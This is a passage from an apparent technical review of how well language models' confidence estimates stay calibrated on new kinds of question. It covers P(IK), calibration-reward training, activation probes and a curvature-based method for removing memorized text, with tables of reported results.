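Success on live questions shows that the model did not retrieve a stored answer, which counts against the stored-association hypothesis as a full explanation of its probabilities. But it doesn't show that the model has a general uncertainty signal. About a third of the yes-or-no questions in Metaculus's spring tournament resolved as yes, so a program that answered 33% every time would have been almost perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of about 0.22.

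Beating the base rate is therefore a better test than calibration alone, and it can be hard without search. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) tested six models on questions from the prediction market Polymarket that resolved after their cutoffs. The strongest models barely beat a forecast made from the overall frequency of outcomes. The Brier score also depended more on the category of event than on the model's capacity.

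ForecastBench creates some of its questions from templates filled with regularly published data, such as share prices. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that language models may have an advantage on these questions because answering them involves looking up large amounts of data and finding base rates. Questions from prediction markets more often concern one-off events, and in July 2026 Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on those too. But forecasters on ForecastBench see the current market price, so a system can do well on market questions partly by staying close to it.

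Fezzi's study comes closest to comparing a language model with a system that uses only similar past cases. It compared Claude Opus 5.5 with a conventional statistical model trained on features of about 1,700 earlier cancer trials, such as the type of sponsor and the kind of treatment. On the 136 newer trials, Claude had an AUROC of 0.722 and the statistical model had 0.566. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.007 to 0.305, so Claude probably used more than those features. It could still have drawn on similar trials in its training text, such as earlier tests of the same class of drug.

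## How much calibration degrades on new kinds of question

A forecasting question about next month has no stored answer, but it often resembles earlier questions about the same kind of event. The change is bigger when a confidence estimate is developed on one kind of question and then used on another. In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues trained models on trivia to estimate, before answering a question, the probability that they would answer it correctly. They called this P(IK), for "probability that I know", and tested the models on arithmetic, programming and other tasks.

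### P(IK)

The researchers sampled 30 answers to each trivia question to make the training data. If 20 of the 30 were right, the question went into the training set 20 times with the label "I know" and ten times with the label "I don't know", so the ideal prediction for "I know" was about 0.67. They added a small output layer to the model to make this prediction and trained the whole network along with it, whereas training a probe leaves the network unchanged.

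P(IK) was very well calibrated on new trivia questions. The table shows how the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, did on other tasks. "Varied" training added arithmetic, Python programming and story completion to the trivia. Neither the trivia-only training nor the varied training included the school mathematics problems in GSM8K.

| Test questions | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, varied | Brier score, trivia only | Brier score, varied |
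|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Python programming | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

Ranking carried over to new kinds of question better than calibration did. After training on trivia alone, P(IK) was even better at ranking arithmetic questions than trivia questions, but its Brier score on arithmetic was worse. This can happen when the order is right but the numbers are too low, and P(IK) was too low on most of the new tasks. The worst results were on story completion, in which the model supplies the last word of a passage. P(IK) was low for nearly every passage, its ranking was poor, and its Brier score was 0.431, far worse than the 0.25 that a constant prediction of 0.5 would get.

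Varied training improved both scores on GSM8K, but the model trained this way was overconfident there, whereas the model trained only on trivia was mostly underconfident. Raising every P(IK) on unfamiliar tasks would therefore have helped the trivia-only model but made the other more overconfident.

P(IK) also changed with information in the prompt, although the training questions came with none. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the model gave a P(IK) of 18%. Adding a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame to the prompt raised P(IK) to 78%.

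A prediction like this might only measure how hard a question is for any model. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of the same size that were pretrained on different text. On questions that only model A answered correctly, the average P(IK) was 0.463 for A and 0.409 for B. On questions that only model B answered correctly, it was 0.408 for A and 0.477 for B. P(IK) therefore contained some information about the particular model, but the differences were small, at about six points.

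### Losses in current reasoning models

Recent studies train reasoning models to write a probability after their answer, so the confidence they measure is a verbal statement. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen3 8B on mathematics in several ways. They tested it on eight mathematics sets and eight sets of other kinds, including trivia, search queries and reading comprehension. One of the training methods, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), uses the reward

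$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

where $c$ is the stated confidence and $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer costs the model 0.81 if it stated a confidence of 0.9, but only 0.04 if it stated 0.2.

After this training, the average ECE was 0.145 on mathematics and 0.312 on the other sets. On NQ-Open, a set of real search queries, the model answered 23% of the questions correctly, but its average confidence was about 76%, a gap of 52.4 percentage points.

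In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on about 30,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. The models state their confidence before reasoning and again after answering. The table gives results for the confidence stated after answering, on new mathematics problems, the science questions in GPQA and two sets of factual questions.

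| Test questions | Accuracy, 7B (%) | ECE, 7B | Accuracy, 30B (%) | ECE, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New mathematics problems | 78.0 | 0.028 | 81.7 | 0.022 |
| GPQA | 38.2 | 0.093 | 58.0 | 0.025 |
| TriviaQA | 63.0 | 0.082 | 57.0 | 0.111 |
| SimpleQA | 5.0 | 0.296 | 4.9 | 0.399 |

The smaller model's ECE was about three times as high on GPQA and TriviaQA as on mathematics, and ten times as high on SimpleQA. The larger model was almost as well calibrated on GPQA as on mathematics, but did worse than the smaller one on TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Both were still much better calibrated than before the confidence training, when their ECE on SimpleQA was 0.720 and 0.887.

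In both studies, "shift" means that the test questions differ from those used to train the confidence estimates. The underlying model may already have been trained on the subject.

### Harder questions or unfamiliar ones

Most of the new test sets were also harder than the mathematics sets. A model that always states a confidence of 0.85 has an ECE of 0.05 on a set where it gets 80% right and 0.45 on a set where it gets 40% right, even if both sets are about the same subject. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that four reasoning models often stated confidences above 85%, particularly for wrong answers, and that high accuracy often hid this overconfidence.

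In *CALIBER*, a 30-billion-parameter comparison model that states its confidence only before reasoning comes very close to the imaginary model. If its confidence had been exactly 0.805 on every question, its ECE would have been the absolute difference between its accuracy and 0.805.

| Test questions | Accuracy | Measured ECE | Distance from 0.805 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New mathematics problems | 0.828 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
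| GPQA | 0.614 | 0.190 | 0.191 |
| TriviaQA | 0.621 | 0.183 | 0.184 |
| SimpleQA | 0.049 | 0.756 | 0.756 |

The match is almost exact, and the same constant also reproduces the model's four Brier scores. The model's ECE on mathematics was among the lowest in the study, but its AUROC was 0.508, so its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Its ECE rose from 0.023 to 0.756 after the shift, while its confidence hardly changed. The model lacked a working estimate of its accuracy even before the shift, so the higher ECE does not reflect the loss of one.

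Difficulty has a large effect on calibration even when the task stays the same. In LifeEval, the age-at-death task devised by Michael and colleagues, life tables give the true probability that a guess falls within a set number of years of the correct age. The models were overconfident when the guess had to be within one year. They were underconfident when it had to be within 20 years, with an average stated confidence of 80.5% against a true probability of 92.0%. From the one-year version to the 20-year version, the true probability rose by 82 percentage points, while stated confidence rose by 46.

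Michael and colleagues also measured how fast overconfidence grew with difficulty. A model whose confidence never changed would have a slope of 1, meaning that its overconfidence would grow by one point for every point by which the task got harder. The average slope was 0.73 for six ordinary chat models and 0.17 for five reasoning models. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, so its confidence hardly responded to difficulty. The reasoning models' better result may depend on the task, because LifeEval questions state the margin of error, which indicates how hard they are, while search queries include no comparable sign of difficulty.

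The model that Wang and colleagues trained has the same problem even within mathematics, its training domain. Its accuracy was 39 points lower on MinervaMath, a set of harder problems, than on MATH-500, but its average confidence was only about 10 points lower. ECE rose from 0.075 to 0.231.

Their results also allow a comparison at roughly equal accuracy. On four of the eight non-mathematical sets, the model got fewer than a third of the answers right, and its average ECE was 0.46. On the other four, its average accuracy was 63% and its average ECE was 0.16, close to the 65% and 0.145 for mathematics. Nearly all of the extra calibration error came from the four hardest sets. Unfamiliarity may still have contributed to that error, but the model got at least 43% right on every mathematics set, so none was hard enough for a comparison.

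Ranking did get worse at equal accuracy, with AUROC averaging 0.68 on those four easier non-mathematical sets and 0.82 on mathematics. With P(IK), by contrast, ranking held up better than calibration. The mix of questions may explain part of the difference in AUROC, since competition sets with values of up to 0.94 raised the mathematics average.

Differences in accuracy don't fully explain differences in calibration. The 30-billion-parameter CALIBER model had similar accuracy on GPQA (58.0%) and TriviaQA (57.0%), but its ECE was 0.025 on GPQA and 0.111 on TriviaQA. The GPQA set has only 198 questions, so the exact size of this difference is uncertain. One possible reason for it is that science problems that require reasoning are closer to the model's mathematics training than trivia is. Another is that GPQA offers four options, so even a guess has a 25% chance of being right.

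### Holding the test questions fixed

Changing the training questions while keeping the test questions the same separates shift from difficulty. Let $E(a \to b)$ be the ECE on questions of kind $b$ after fitting the confidence estimate on kind $a$. The average cost of the shift between two kinds is

$$\tfrac12\bigl[\,E(a \to b) - E(b \to b) + E(b \to a) - E(a \to a)\,\bigr]$$

Each difference compares two estimates on the same test questions, so difficulty cancels out, provided that the training leaves the model's answers unchanged.

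*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) provides the figures for this calculation. They trained a probe on the model's activations at the end of its response to predict whether a second response to the same question would give the same answer. They then rescaled the predictions using other questions. Neither step used the correct answers or changed the model. For mathematics, they fitted the estimate on either GSM8K or PolyMath, a multilingual set, and tested it on the other. For general questions, they did the same with every pairing of three sets: TriviaQA, school science questions and search queries. The table gives the average ECE with and without these changes of dataset, for nine reasoning models on mathematics and six on general questions.

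| Source of confidence | Mathematics, same set | Mathematics, other set | General questions, same set | General questions, other set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.293 | 0.290 |
| Token probabilities, rescaled | 0.045 | 0.140 | 0.094 | 0.180 |
| Probe | 0.046 | 0.095 | 0.119 | 0.157 |
| Repeated sampling (100 samples) | 0.037 | 0.035 | 0.144 | 0.141 |

Raw token probabilities and repeated sampling need no fitting, so only a change in the test questions could affect them. Their ECE barely changes, which confirms that the questions in both columns are equally difficult. The shift raises the probe's ECE by 0.049 on mathematics and by 0.038 on general questions.

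The shift makes the probe's calibration moderately worse. The probe was still worse calibrated on general questions without a shift (0.119) than on mathematics with one (0.095). This is partly because it predicts agreement between answers, and models often repeat the same wrong answer to general questions, as the ECE of 0.144 for repeated sampling suggests.

Zollo and colleagues also divided PolyMath problems in eight languages into groups, such as Romance languages and the rest, then fitted the probe on one group and tested it on another. The probe's average ECE was 0.076, which is 0.03 higher than its average on the two mathematics sets without a shift. The ECE of raw token probabilities was also 0.03 higher, so most of the increase may be due to harder questions rather than the change of language.

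The P(IK) experiments also make a fair comparison, because Kadavath and colleagues tested both versions of the classifier on the same questions, with the same labels taken from the original model's answers. On arithmetic, the Brier score was 0.194 after trivia training and 0.042 after training that included arithmetic, a difference that difficulty can't explain. The effect of shift can therefore be large between tasks as different as trivia and arithmetic, and much smaller between two sets of mathematics problems.

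### Methods that reduce the loss

Wang and colleagues trace much of the error to the confidence values that a model writes before the calibration training begins. These are nearly all high. Reinforcement learning adjusts only what the model produces, so it rarely has an opportunity to reward a low value. In their analysis, the training signal for a confidence value $c_i$ is

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

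where $\pi_i$ is the probability that the model states $c_i$, $u_i$ is the expected reward for stating it, and $J$ is the average expected reward over all values.

Suppose a model has a 25% chance of being right and states a confidence of 0.9 in 99% of its attempts and 0.3 in the other 1%. The expected squared error is 0.61 for 0.9 and 0.19 for 0.3. The training signal toward 0.3 is the probability of stating it times its improvement over the model's average error, which is only about $0.01 \times 0.42 = 0.004$. If the model stated each value half the time, the signal would be $0.5 \times 0.21 = 0.105$, or 25 times as strong.

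Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised training before the reinforcement learning. It samples 50 responses to each mathematics question and gives each response the target

$$c^* = 0.5\,q + 0.5\,z$$

where $q$ is the share of the 50 that are right and $z$ is 1 or 0 for the response itself. If 30 of the 50 are right, the target is 0.8 for a right response and 0.3 for a wrong one. The training set contains equally many examples of each target value, so low confidence is no longer rare. The model learns to state low confidence after wrong answers, but it does not train on the reasoning that led to them.

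With this extra stage, RLCR's average ECE fell from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on the non-mathematical sets. On NQ-Open, ECE fell from 0.524 to 0.309. The confidence values also became much more varied. On the non-mathematical sets, the three most common values made up 66% of the model's confidence statements before the extra stage and 10% after it.

Some of the gain on hard sets could come simply from stating lower confidence on every question. CalibSFT without the reinforcement learning lowered the original model's ECE on the non-mathematical sets from 0.469 to 0.255, but it also lowered AUROC from 0.657 to 0.612. On GSM8K, where the model got about 95% right, ECE rose from 0.034 to 0.306 because the model had become badly underconfident. Adding RLCR reduced ECE on GSM8K to 0.028 and raised AUROC on the non-mathematical sets to 0.713, so the combined method did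 more than lower the model's confidence.

Wang and colleagues measured how many questions a model could answer if it declined those below a confidence threshold and had to keep its error rate under 20% with high statistical certainty. The RLCR model could answer 86% of the mathematics questions. On the other sets, no threshold met the requirement, so it could answer none. With CalibSFT it could answer 20%, still well below the roughly 55% that a perfect ranking of the answers by confidence would have allowed.

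Finlay and colleagues train the model to state its confidence before reasoning and again after answering, with a different target each time. The model has seen only the question when it makes the first statement, so they train that statement to match the share of sampled attempts that succeed. After answering, the model can also consider its own solution, so they train the second statement on whether that particular answer is right.

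Finlay and colleagues tested this choice by swapping the two targets. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the swap changed ECE little on mathematics, from 0.028 to 0.024, but raised it from 0.296 to 0.529 on SimpleQA. A developer who checked calibration only on mathematics would have chosen the swapped version, which does much worse on SimpleQA. Finlay and colleagues suggest that the first statement captures general signs of difficulty in a question, which helps on new subjects, but they have not tested this explanation directly.

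Rescaling is the easiest remedy, but it can make calibration worse. When Zollo and colleagues rescaled token probabilities, the ECE on mathematics was 0.045 if the rescaling was fitted on questions from the same set, but 0.140 if it was fitted on questions from the other set. Without rescaling, it was 0.101. Rescaling relies on the relation between token probability and agreement staying the same, and that relation differed between the two sets.

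### Training on random numbers

Some probabilistic skills transfer much further. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned twelve models on prompts that ask for one random number from a named distribution, such as a Gaussian with a given mean and spread. Language models are normally poor at this and keep returning the same few numbers. The researchers trained the models on 24 families of distributions and tested them on 12 others. Some of the test families closely resembled those used in training, but one had four separate peaks, unlike anything in the training set.

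The error measure was the average distance between the model's sorted numbers and where they should have fallen, relative to the width of the distribution. Training typically reduced this error by a factor of two to four, both on new families of distributions and on new settings of the familiar ones. There was also some transfer to ordinary language. Most of the models gave more varied answers when asked for a random city or animal, but results were mixed when they were asked for exam questions with the correct answers spread evenly over options A to D. Accuracy on GSM8K fell substantially after training.

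Baldelli and colleagues distinguish calibration to a distribution that the prompt specifies or implies from epistemic calibration, which concerns a model's uncertainty about what is true. If a prompt asks for a simulated coin that lands heads 70% of the time, a calibrated model writes "heads" in about 70% of its replies, and neither "heads" nor "tails" is wrong. But a model that answers a search query has to estimate its own chance of being right, because the prompt doesn't give that number.

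The experiment is therefore evidence that training can teach a model to produce outputs that match a given probability, even for unfamiliar distributions. That skill would improve confidence from repeated sampling only if the model also had a good estimate of how likely each answer was to be right. Baldelli and colleagues did not compare confidence with accuracy in any of their tests, so their results don't show whether training on random numbers would reduce the 52-point gap on NQ-Open.

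## What trained confidence tracks near and far from its training questions

A higher ECE on a new kind of question shows that a confidence estimate has got worse, but not what the estimate depends on for those questions. To find out, Yax and colleagues trained ten open-weight models in September 2026 to predict their own accuracy, then compared the predictions with the models' actual accuracy and the consistency of their outputs. Their study is the most direct test so far of the three hypotheses.

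### Training models to predict their accuracy

The models chose between options without reasoning first. The five question sets were four-option and ten-option versions of MMLU-Pro (mostly academic subjects), four-option medical exam questions from MedMCQA, and four-option and ten-option sets of generated arithmetic problems such as 48,213 × 87. Most wrong options in arithmetic had the same first and last digits as the right one, so a model couldn't rule them out by size alone.

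The researchers measured accuracy on a question as the probability the model gave to the right option. They gave each network a LoRA adapter and a linear probe on its final activations, and trained both to predict this probability before the model answered. As with P(IK), this training changed the network itself. The adapted network could no longer answer questions, so it was predicting the original model's accuracy.

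Yax and colleagues split each set by topic. Models trained on MMLU-Pro subjects such as biology and law were tested on computer science, history and philosophy. For MedMCQA, the test topics were ophthalmology, physiology and skin. For arithmetic, the test topic was multiplication by a one-digit number, which is much closer to the training topics, which included one-digit addition and multiplication by longer numbers. They searched 10,000 random splits for ones with similar accuracy on the training and test topics. The remaining differences averaged 0.7 to 4.4 percentage points, so difficulty can explain little of what follows.

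The percentages the models stated before training had a correlation of 0.04 with accuracy on the test topics, compared with 0.73 for the probe's predictions after training. This comparison favors training because it also switches from stated percentages to a probe. The models' own option probabilities, which need no training, would have been a stronger baseline.

### A confident wrong answer

Output consistency is $1 - H/\log M$, where $H$ is the entropy of the probabilities of the $M$ options. Suppose a model gives 0.97 to a wrong option and 0.01 to each of the other three, including the right one. The entropy is 0.168, so the consistency is $1 - 0.168/\ln 4 = 0.88$, while the accuracy is 0.01. If the 0.97 were on the right option, the consistency would still be 0.88, but the accuracy would be 0.97. We can therefore use confident wrong answers to tell whether a trained confidence follows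 consistency or accuracy.

For Qwen3.5 9B on the medical test topics, a plot of trained confidence against accuracy is U-shaped. Confidence is high where accuracy is close to 1, falls in the middle, and rises again on many questions where accuracy is close to 0, because the model reliably picks the same wrong option. Confidence increases almost linearly with consistency. Its correlation is 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy.

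Confidence also never fell below 25% on these questions, although accuracy often did. This is expected if the network can detect how concentrated its answers are but not which of them are wrong. If it has no preference among four options, its expected accuracy is 25%, and a strong preference usually comes with higher accuracy.

On the arithmetic test questions, the same model's confidence instead correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). Across all ten models, confidence's correlation with accuracy was 0.12 lower than its correlation with consistency on MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA, but 0.27 higher on arithmetic.

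A confidence that follows consistency can still be calibrated. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.97 to one option and 0.01 to each of the others on 100 questions, and the favoured option is right on 80 of them. The average accuracy is 0.78, so a confidence of 0.78 on every question is calibrated, though it can't separate the 80 right answers from the 20 wrong ones. In a subject where the favoured option is right on only 50 of 100 questions, the average accuracy is 0.49, and the same confidence is 0.29 too high. The accuracy that goes with a given consistency depends on the subject, and a network trained on other subjects has no direct way to learn it. Yax and colleagues reported correlations, not ECE, so their results don't show how large this error was.

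### Distance from the training questions

Yax and colleagues also tested every trained model on all five sets. When models were trained on arithmetic, their confidence tracked accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on science and medicine. When models were trained on science or medicine, their confidence tracked consistency on every set, including arithmetic. The arithmetic questions were the same in both cases, so they alone can't explain why the arithmetic-trained models' confidence tracked accuracy.

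To study single questions, they converted the text of each one into a list of 1,024 numbers with an embedding model, which gives similar texts similar numbers. A test question's distance was its average distance from the 100 nearest training questions. They compared this with

$$\Delta e = |\text{accuracy} - \text{confidence}| - |\text{consistency} - \text{confidence}|$$

which is positive when confidence is closer to consistency than to accuracy. For the model that gives 0.97 to a wrong option, a confidence of 0.80 gives $\Delta e = 0.79 - 0.08 = 0.71$. Across 38,581 test questions and the five training sets, $\Delta e$ rose with distance, with a correlation of 0.49.

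This supports similarity-based association as an explanation for accuracy tracking, but distance accounts for only about a quarter of the variation. Arithmetic questions make up 62% of the test set. They were the closest in topic to the training questions, and the models' confidence tracked accuracy most clearly on them. The trend may therefore largely reflect the difference between arithmetic and the other topics.

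A second version of the experiment adds to this suspicion. The final activations determine the option probabilities, so a probe there might pick up consistency simply because it is close to the output. Yax and colleagues retrained everything with the probe moved to the middle of the network. Confidence still followed consistency on science and medicine, which counts against that explanation. But its advantage in tracking accuracy on arithmetic almost disappeared, and the correlation between distance and $\Delta e$ fell from 0.49 to 0.07.

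Confidence began to follow consistency early in training on every set. On MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA, further passes through the data made it follow accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but it still followed consistency on the test topics. The network had apparently memorized how well the original model did on each training question, as the stored-association hypothesis predicts. Consistency tracking is closer to a general uncertainty signal because it works on any topic, but it predicts correctness only where the answers a model strongly prefers are usually right.

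### Knowledge of one's record and knowledge of one's state

Yax and colleagues interpret consistency tracking as first-person metacognition, where the model reads a property of its own state. They compare accuracy tracking to third-person metacognition, which is what an outside observer could learn by watching the model answer questions. A model that has learned how accurate it is in arithmetic can predict its accuracy on other arithmetic questions, but has little basis for predicting its accuracy in medicine.

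On this view, it makes sense that consistency is what generalizes. A model trained on text that contains errors may encode a false claim as strongly as a true one, and its internal state may not distinguish the two. Yax and colleagues note that in a 2021 experiment by Caziot and Mamassian, human confidence in perceptual judgements also followed self-consistency more closely than accuracy. That experiment defined consistency differently, as the chance of giving the same answer again.

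The arithmetic result doesn't fit the idea of a record very well. All the arithmetic test questions belong to one topic, so a model whose confidence depended only on its record by topic would give them all the same confidence. A correlation of 0.99 within that topic requires much finer information. The length of the numbers might supply some of it, and the network may also have learned to multiply. It was trained on 108,000 problems to predict the original model's probability for the right option, and the surest way to do that is to work out which option is right. If the network does this, its confidence reflects better arithmetic rather than better self-knowledge. The weaker result from the middle of the network also fits this explanation, because a probe there leaves fewer layers for the calculation. Checking whether the adapted network can identify the right options would test the explanation.

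The models were also small enough to run on a single graphics processor, with weights compressed to four bits each, and the distances came from a single embedding model. The restriction to immediate answers may matter most, because a model that reasons first might catch an error it makes every time it answers immediately. Its consistency would then be a better sign that its answer is correct.

### What another model's activations can predict

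If a model's confidence depends on its own state, its activations should predict its errors better than another model's activations do. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* with Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They gave each question to all three models and trained probes on each model's activations to predict whether one particular model would answer correctly.

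On the full test sets, a model's own activations had little or no advantage over another model's. The other model's activations did about as well for two of the three models on factual questions and for all three on mathematics. One reason is that two models were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems, so a probe that had learned which questions are hard for language models in general would do well for any of them.

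Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations now had an advantage of about 5%, which was statistically significant in all nine combinations of model and dataset. They still had no advantage on mathematics questions.

The 5% gap probably overstates how much a model's activations reveal about its own errors. On a question that Llama gets right and Gemma gets wrong, any sign in Gemma's activations that Gemma will fail makes the prediction for Llama worse. The gap therefore combines the benefit of using Llama's own information with the harm of using Gemma's. It still suggests that the activations contain some information specific to each model, as did the six-point differences in P(IK) between Kadavath and colleagues' two models. In mathematics, another model could predict success equally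 well, which fits the comparison with an outside observer.

### Probes on new datasets

Other 2026 studies trained probes without changing the network, and most found that the probes transferred poorly. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes. They kept the test questions fixed and made the training data less and less similar to those questions.

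The prediction-rejection ratio measures how quickly the average quality of the remaining answers rises as one discards the least confident ones. It is 1 for the best possible order of discarding and 0 for a random order. The table gives this ratio for Llama 3.1 8B on three sets of short-answer questions. The last column uses the probability of the model's whole answer as the measure of confidence, which requires no training.

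| Training data for the probe | Middle-layer probe | Final-layer probe | Answer probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Nine other datasets | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| One other question set | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.57 |
| Three summarization sets | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.57 |
| One summarization set | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.57 |

The middle-layer probe beat the answer probability only when it was trained on the same dataset it was tested on. The final-layer probe did nearly as well in that case but much worse when tested on other datasets. This agrees with the two versions of Yax and colleagues' experiment, in which the part of confidence that depended on the training set was much stronger at the end of the network than in the middle.

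When Stacey and colleagues trained and tested linear probes on each dataset separately, the probes still worked well. The activations therefore contained information about correctness for every dataset, but they encoded it differently from one dataset to another.

In an extreme case, reported in *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to separate right from wrong answers on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. On HaluEval, which contains invented wrong answers, these probes had AUROC values of 0.18 to 0.47, worse than guessing. A probe trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99. A linear probe is a direction in activation space, and the directions for the two datasets were almost at right angles (cosine similarity 0.08). *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) also found nearly perpendicular directions for different tasks and gives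 this as the reason probes fail to transfer.

Angles between probes are weak evidence on their own, though. If two activations always have the same value, a probe that reads only the first is at right angles to a probe that reads only the second, yet their outputs are identical. The low AUROC on new datasets is stronger evidence of failure.

It is also unclear whether the probes for different datasets find the same signal in different places or each find a separate clue, such as the length or style of the wrong answers. A score of 0.99 on HaluEval makes separate clues quite plausible, particularly because Cho and colleagues used answers supplied by the datasets instead of the models' own. If the clues differ, the probes' ability to read correctness in every dataset is not evidence for a general uncertainty signal.

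### Evidence for a shared signal

One way to look for a shared signal is to remove such clues from the training data. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, added the word "True" or "False" after each of a model's answers and trained a probe to predict whether the word was appropriate. Half of the right answers and half of the wrong answers were followed by "True", and the rest by "False", so an answer's length and style alone could not help the probe.

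The probes were trained only on TriviaQA. The table gives the AUROC for Gemma 2 2B, including on PopQA, which asks about many obscure people and works.

| Probe | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on right and wrong answers | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Trained with the added words | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.65 |

Across three small models, the new probes had AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.74 on HaluEval and 0.57 to 0.68 on PopQA, and beat the ordinary probes in five of six comparisons. This is some evidence that the signal is partly general, at least among short factual questions. But the two kinds of probe also read activations at different tokens, so Bhandari and colleagues can't attribute the whole improvement to removing misleading clues.

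Training on several datasets also helps. When Cho and colleagues trained probes on three datasets and tested them on another, average AUROC was 0.73 to 0.91 for the five instruction-tuned models, up from 0.39 to 0.66 with training on TruthfulQA alone. For three older GPT-2 models, the average stayed between 0.50 and 0.56. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) also found differences between current models. Probes on a Llama model beat always guessing the most common label by 18.9 percentage points on the dataset they were trained on and by 15.2 on others. Gemma and Qwen probes did worse on average than that baseline on new datasets.

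The shared signal may be largely the one that already determines a model's output. Cho and colleagues found that asking Qwen2 7B whether an answer was true gave an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95 on three ordinary question sets, about as good as reading its activations. *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 kinds of input for a probe. Raw activations were among the best on the training dataset, but several summaries of the token probabilities, or of how much the activations vary between layers, kept more of their performance on new datasets. Probes trained on benchmarks still had some value on claims from longer texts about people, cities and films, although several combinations of probe and subject were close to chance.

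Stacey and colleagues used this difference to build a combined estimate. They ranked each test question by its distance from the training data, with $R$ running from 0 for the nearest to 1 for the farthest, and gave the answer probability a weight of

$$W = \min(1,\; R + 0.5)$$

The probe had the remaining weight, so it contributed up to half of the estimate near the training data and nothing in the farther half of the range. With Llama, the combination scored 0.66 on the probe's own dataset, 0.61 after training on the nine others, and 0.57 in the three remaining cases. The rule resembles what Yax and colleagues' networks learned without explicit instruction, which was to rely on their training record near the training data and on the concentration of their answers farther from it.

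The fallback works only if the answer probability is informative. For long answers, such as summaries, the answer probability scored −0.01, no better than a random order. It also fails on questions about misconceptions, where a model can give a wrong answer a high probability. On TruthfulQA, three measures based on the models' outputs had AUROCs of 0.44 to 0.64 in the four models Cho and colleagues compared, while probes trained on other TruthfulQA questions reached 0.80 to 0.94. The probes could detect confident errors that the output-based measures missed, but only on the kind of question they were trained on.

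## Memorization and confidence inside the network

Two networks can give the same answers with the same probabilities even if one retrieves stored records and the other uses a general uncertainty signal. Researchers who see only the outputs can tell the networks apart only by asking questions that are new to them, and it is hard to be sure which questions are new. Researchers can instead examine what happens inside each network.

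Probes don't show whether the information they detect affects the model's behaviour. Testing that requires an intervention, in which a researcher changes something inside the network and observes the effect on the output. Some interventions remove part of the weights. Another kind, activation steering, instead adds a fixed vector to the activations while the model processes a question.

### Memorized text in the weights

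Loss curvature measures how sharply a model's loss rises when its weights move away from their trained values. If the curvature in some direction is $h$, a small move of length $d$ in that direction raises the loss by about $\tfrac12 h d^2$. A memorized passage has high curvature in some directions, because word-for-word recall depends on precise weights, but those directions differ from passage to passage. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 1,000 for a single text in 100,000 and zero for the rest, while another has a curvature of 2 for every text. The first averages 0.01 and the second 2, so a low average marks a direction that few texts depend on.

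Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, used this idea to remove memorized text from the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. Computing the curvature exactly would take a matrix with as many rows and columns as the model has weights, so they used an approximation called K-FAC. For each weight matrix $W$, they averaged over about 20 million tokens to find the common patterns $v_j$ in the activations that enter the matrix, with strengths $\mu_j$, and the patterns $u_i$ in its output that most affect the loss, with strengths $\lambda_i$. The matrix is then a sum of components:

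$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,u_i v_j^{\top}, \qquad C_{ij} = u_i^{\top} W v_j, \qquad \text{curvature}_{ij} \approx \lambda_i \mu_j$$

They ranked the components by curvature, kept the highest ones that together made up 60% of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero. They did this to two weight matrices in each of three layers, out of 32. The ranking requires no list of memorized texts, but they used one to choose the layers.

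On 500 training passages for which the original model could read 64 tokens and reproduce the next 48, the edit reduced exact recall from 99.9% to 3.4%. On 512 historical quotations not used to choose the edit, recall fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting other text, raising perplexity from 19.0 to 22.8, or about 0.18 nats per token.

Other abilities declined by very different amounts.

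| Task | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Share kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false logic expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 106 |
| Formal fallacies | 54.0 | 52.0 | 96 |
| TriviaQA with the relevant article | 76.0 | 72.0 | 95 |
| TriviaQA from memory | 78.0 | 64.8 | 83 |
| PopQA from memory | 80.7 | 59.8 | 74 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 67.5 | 44.7 | 66 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 | 40 |

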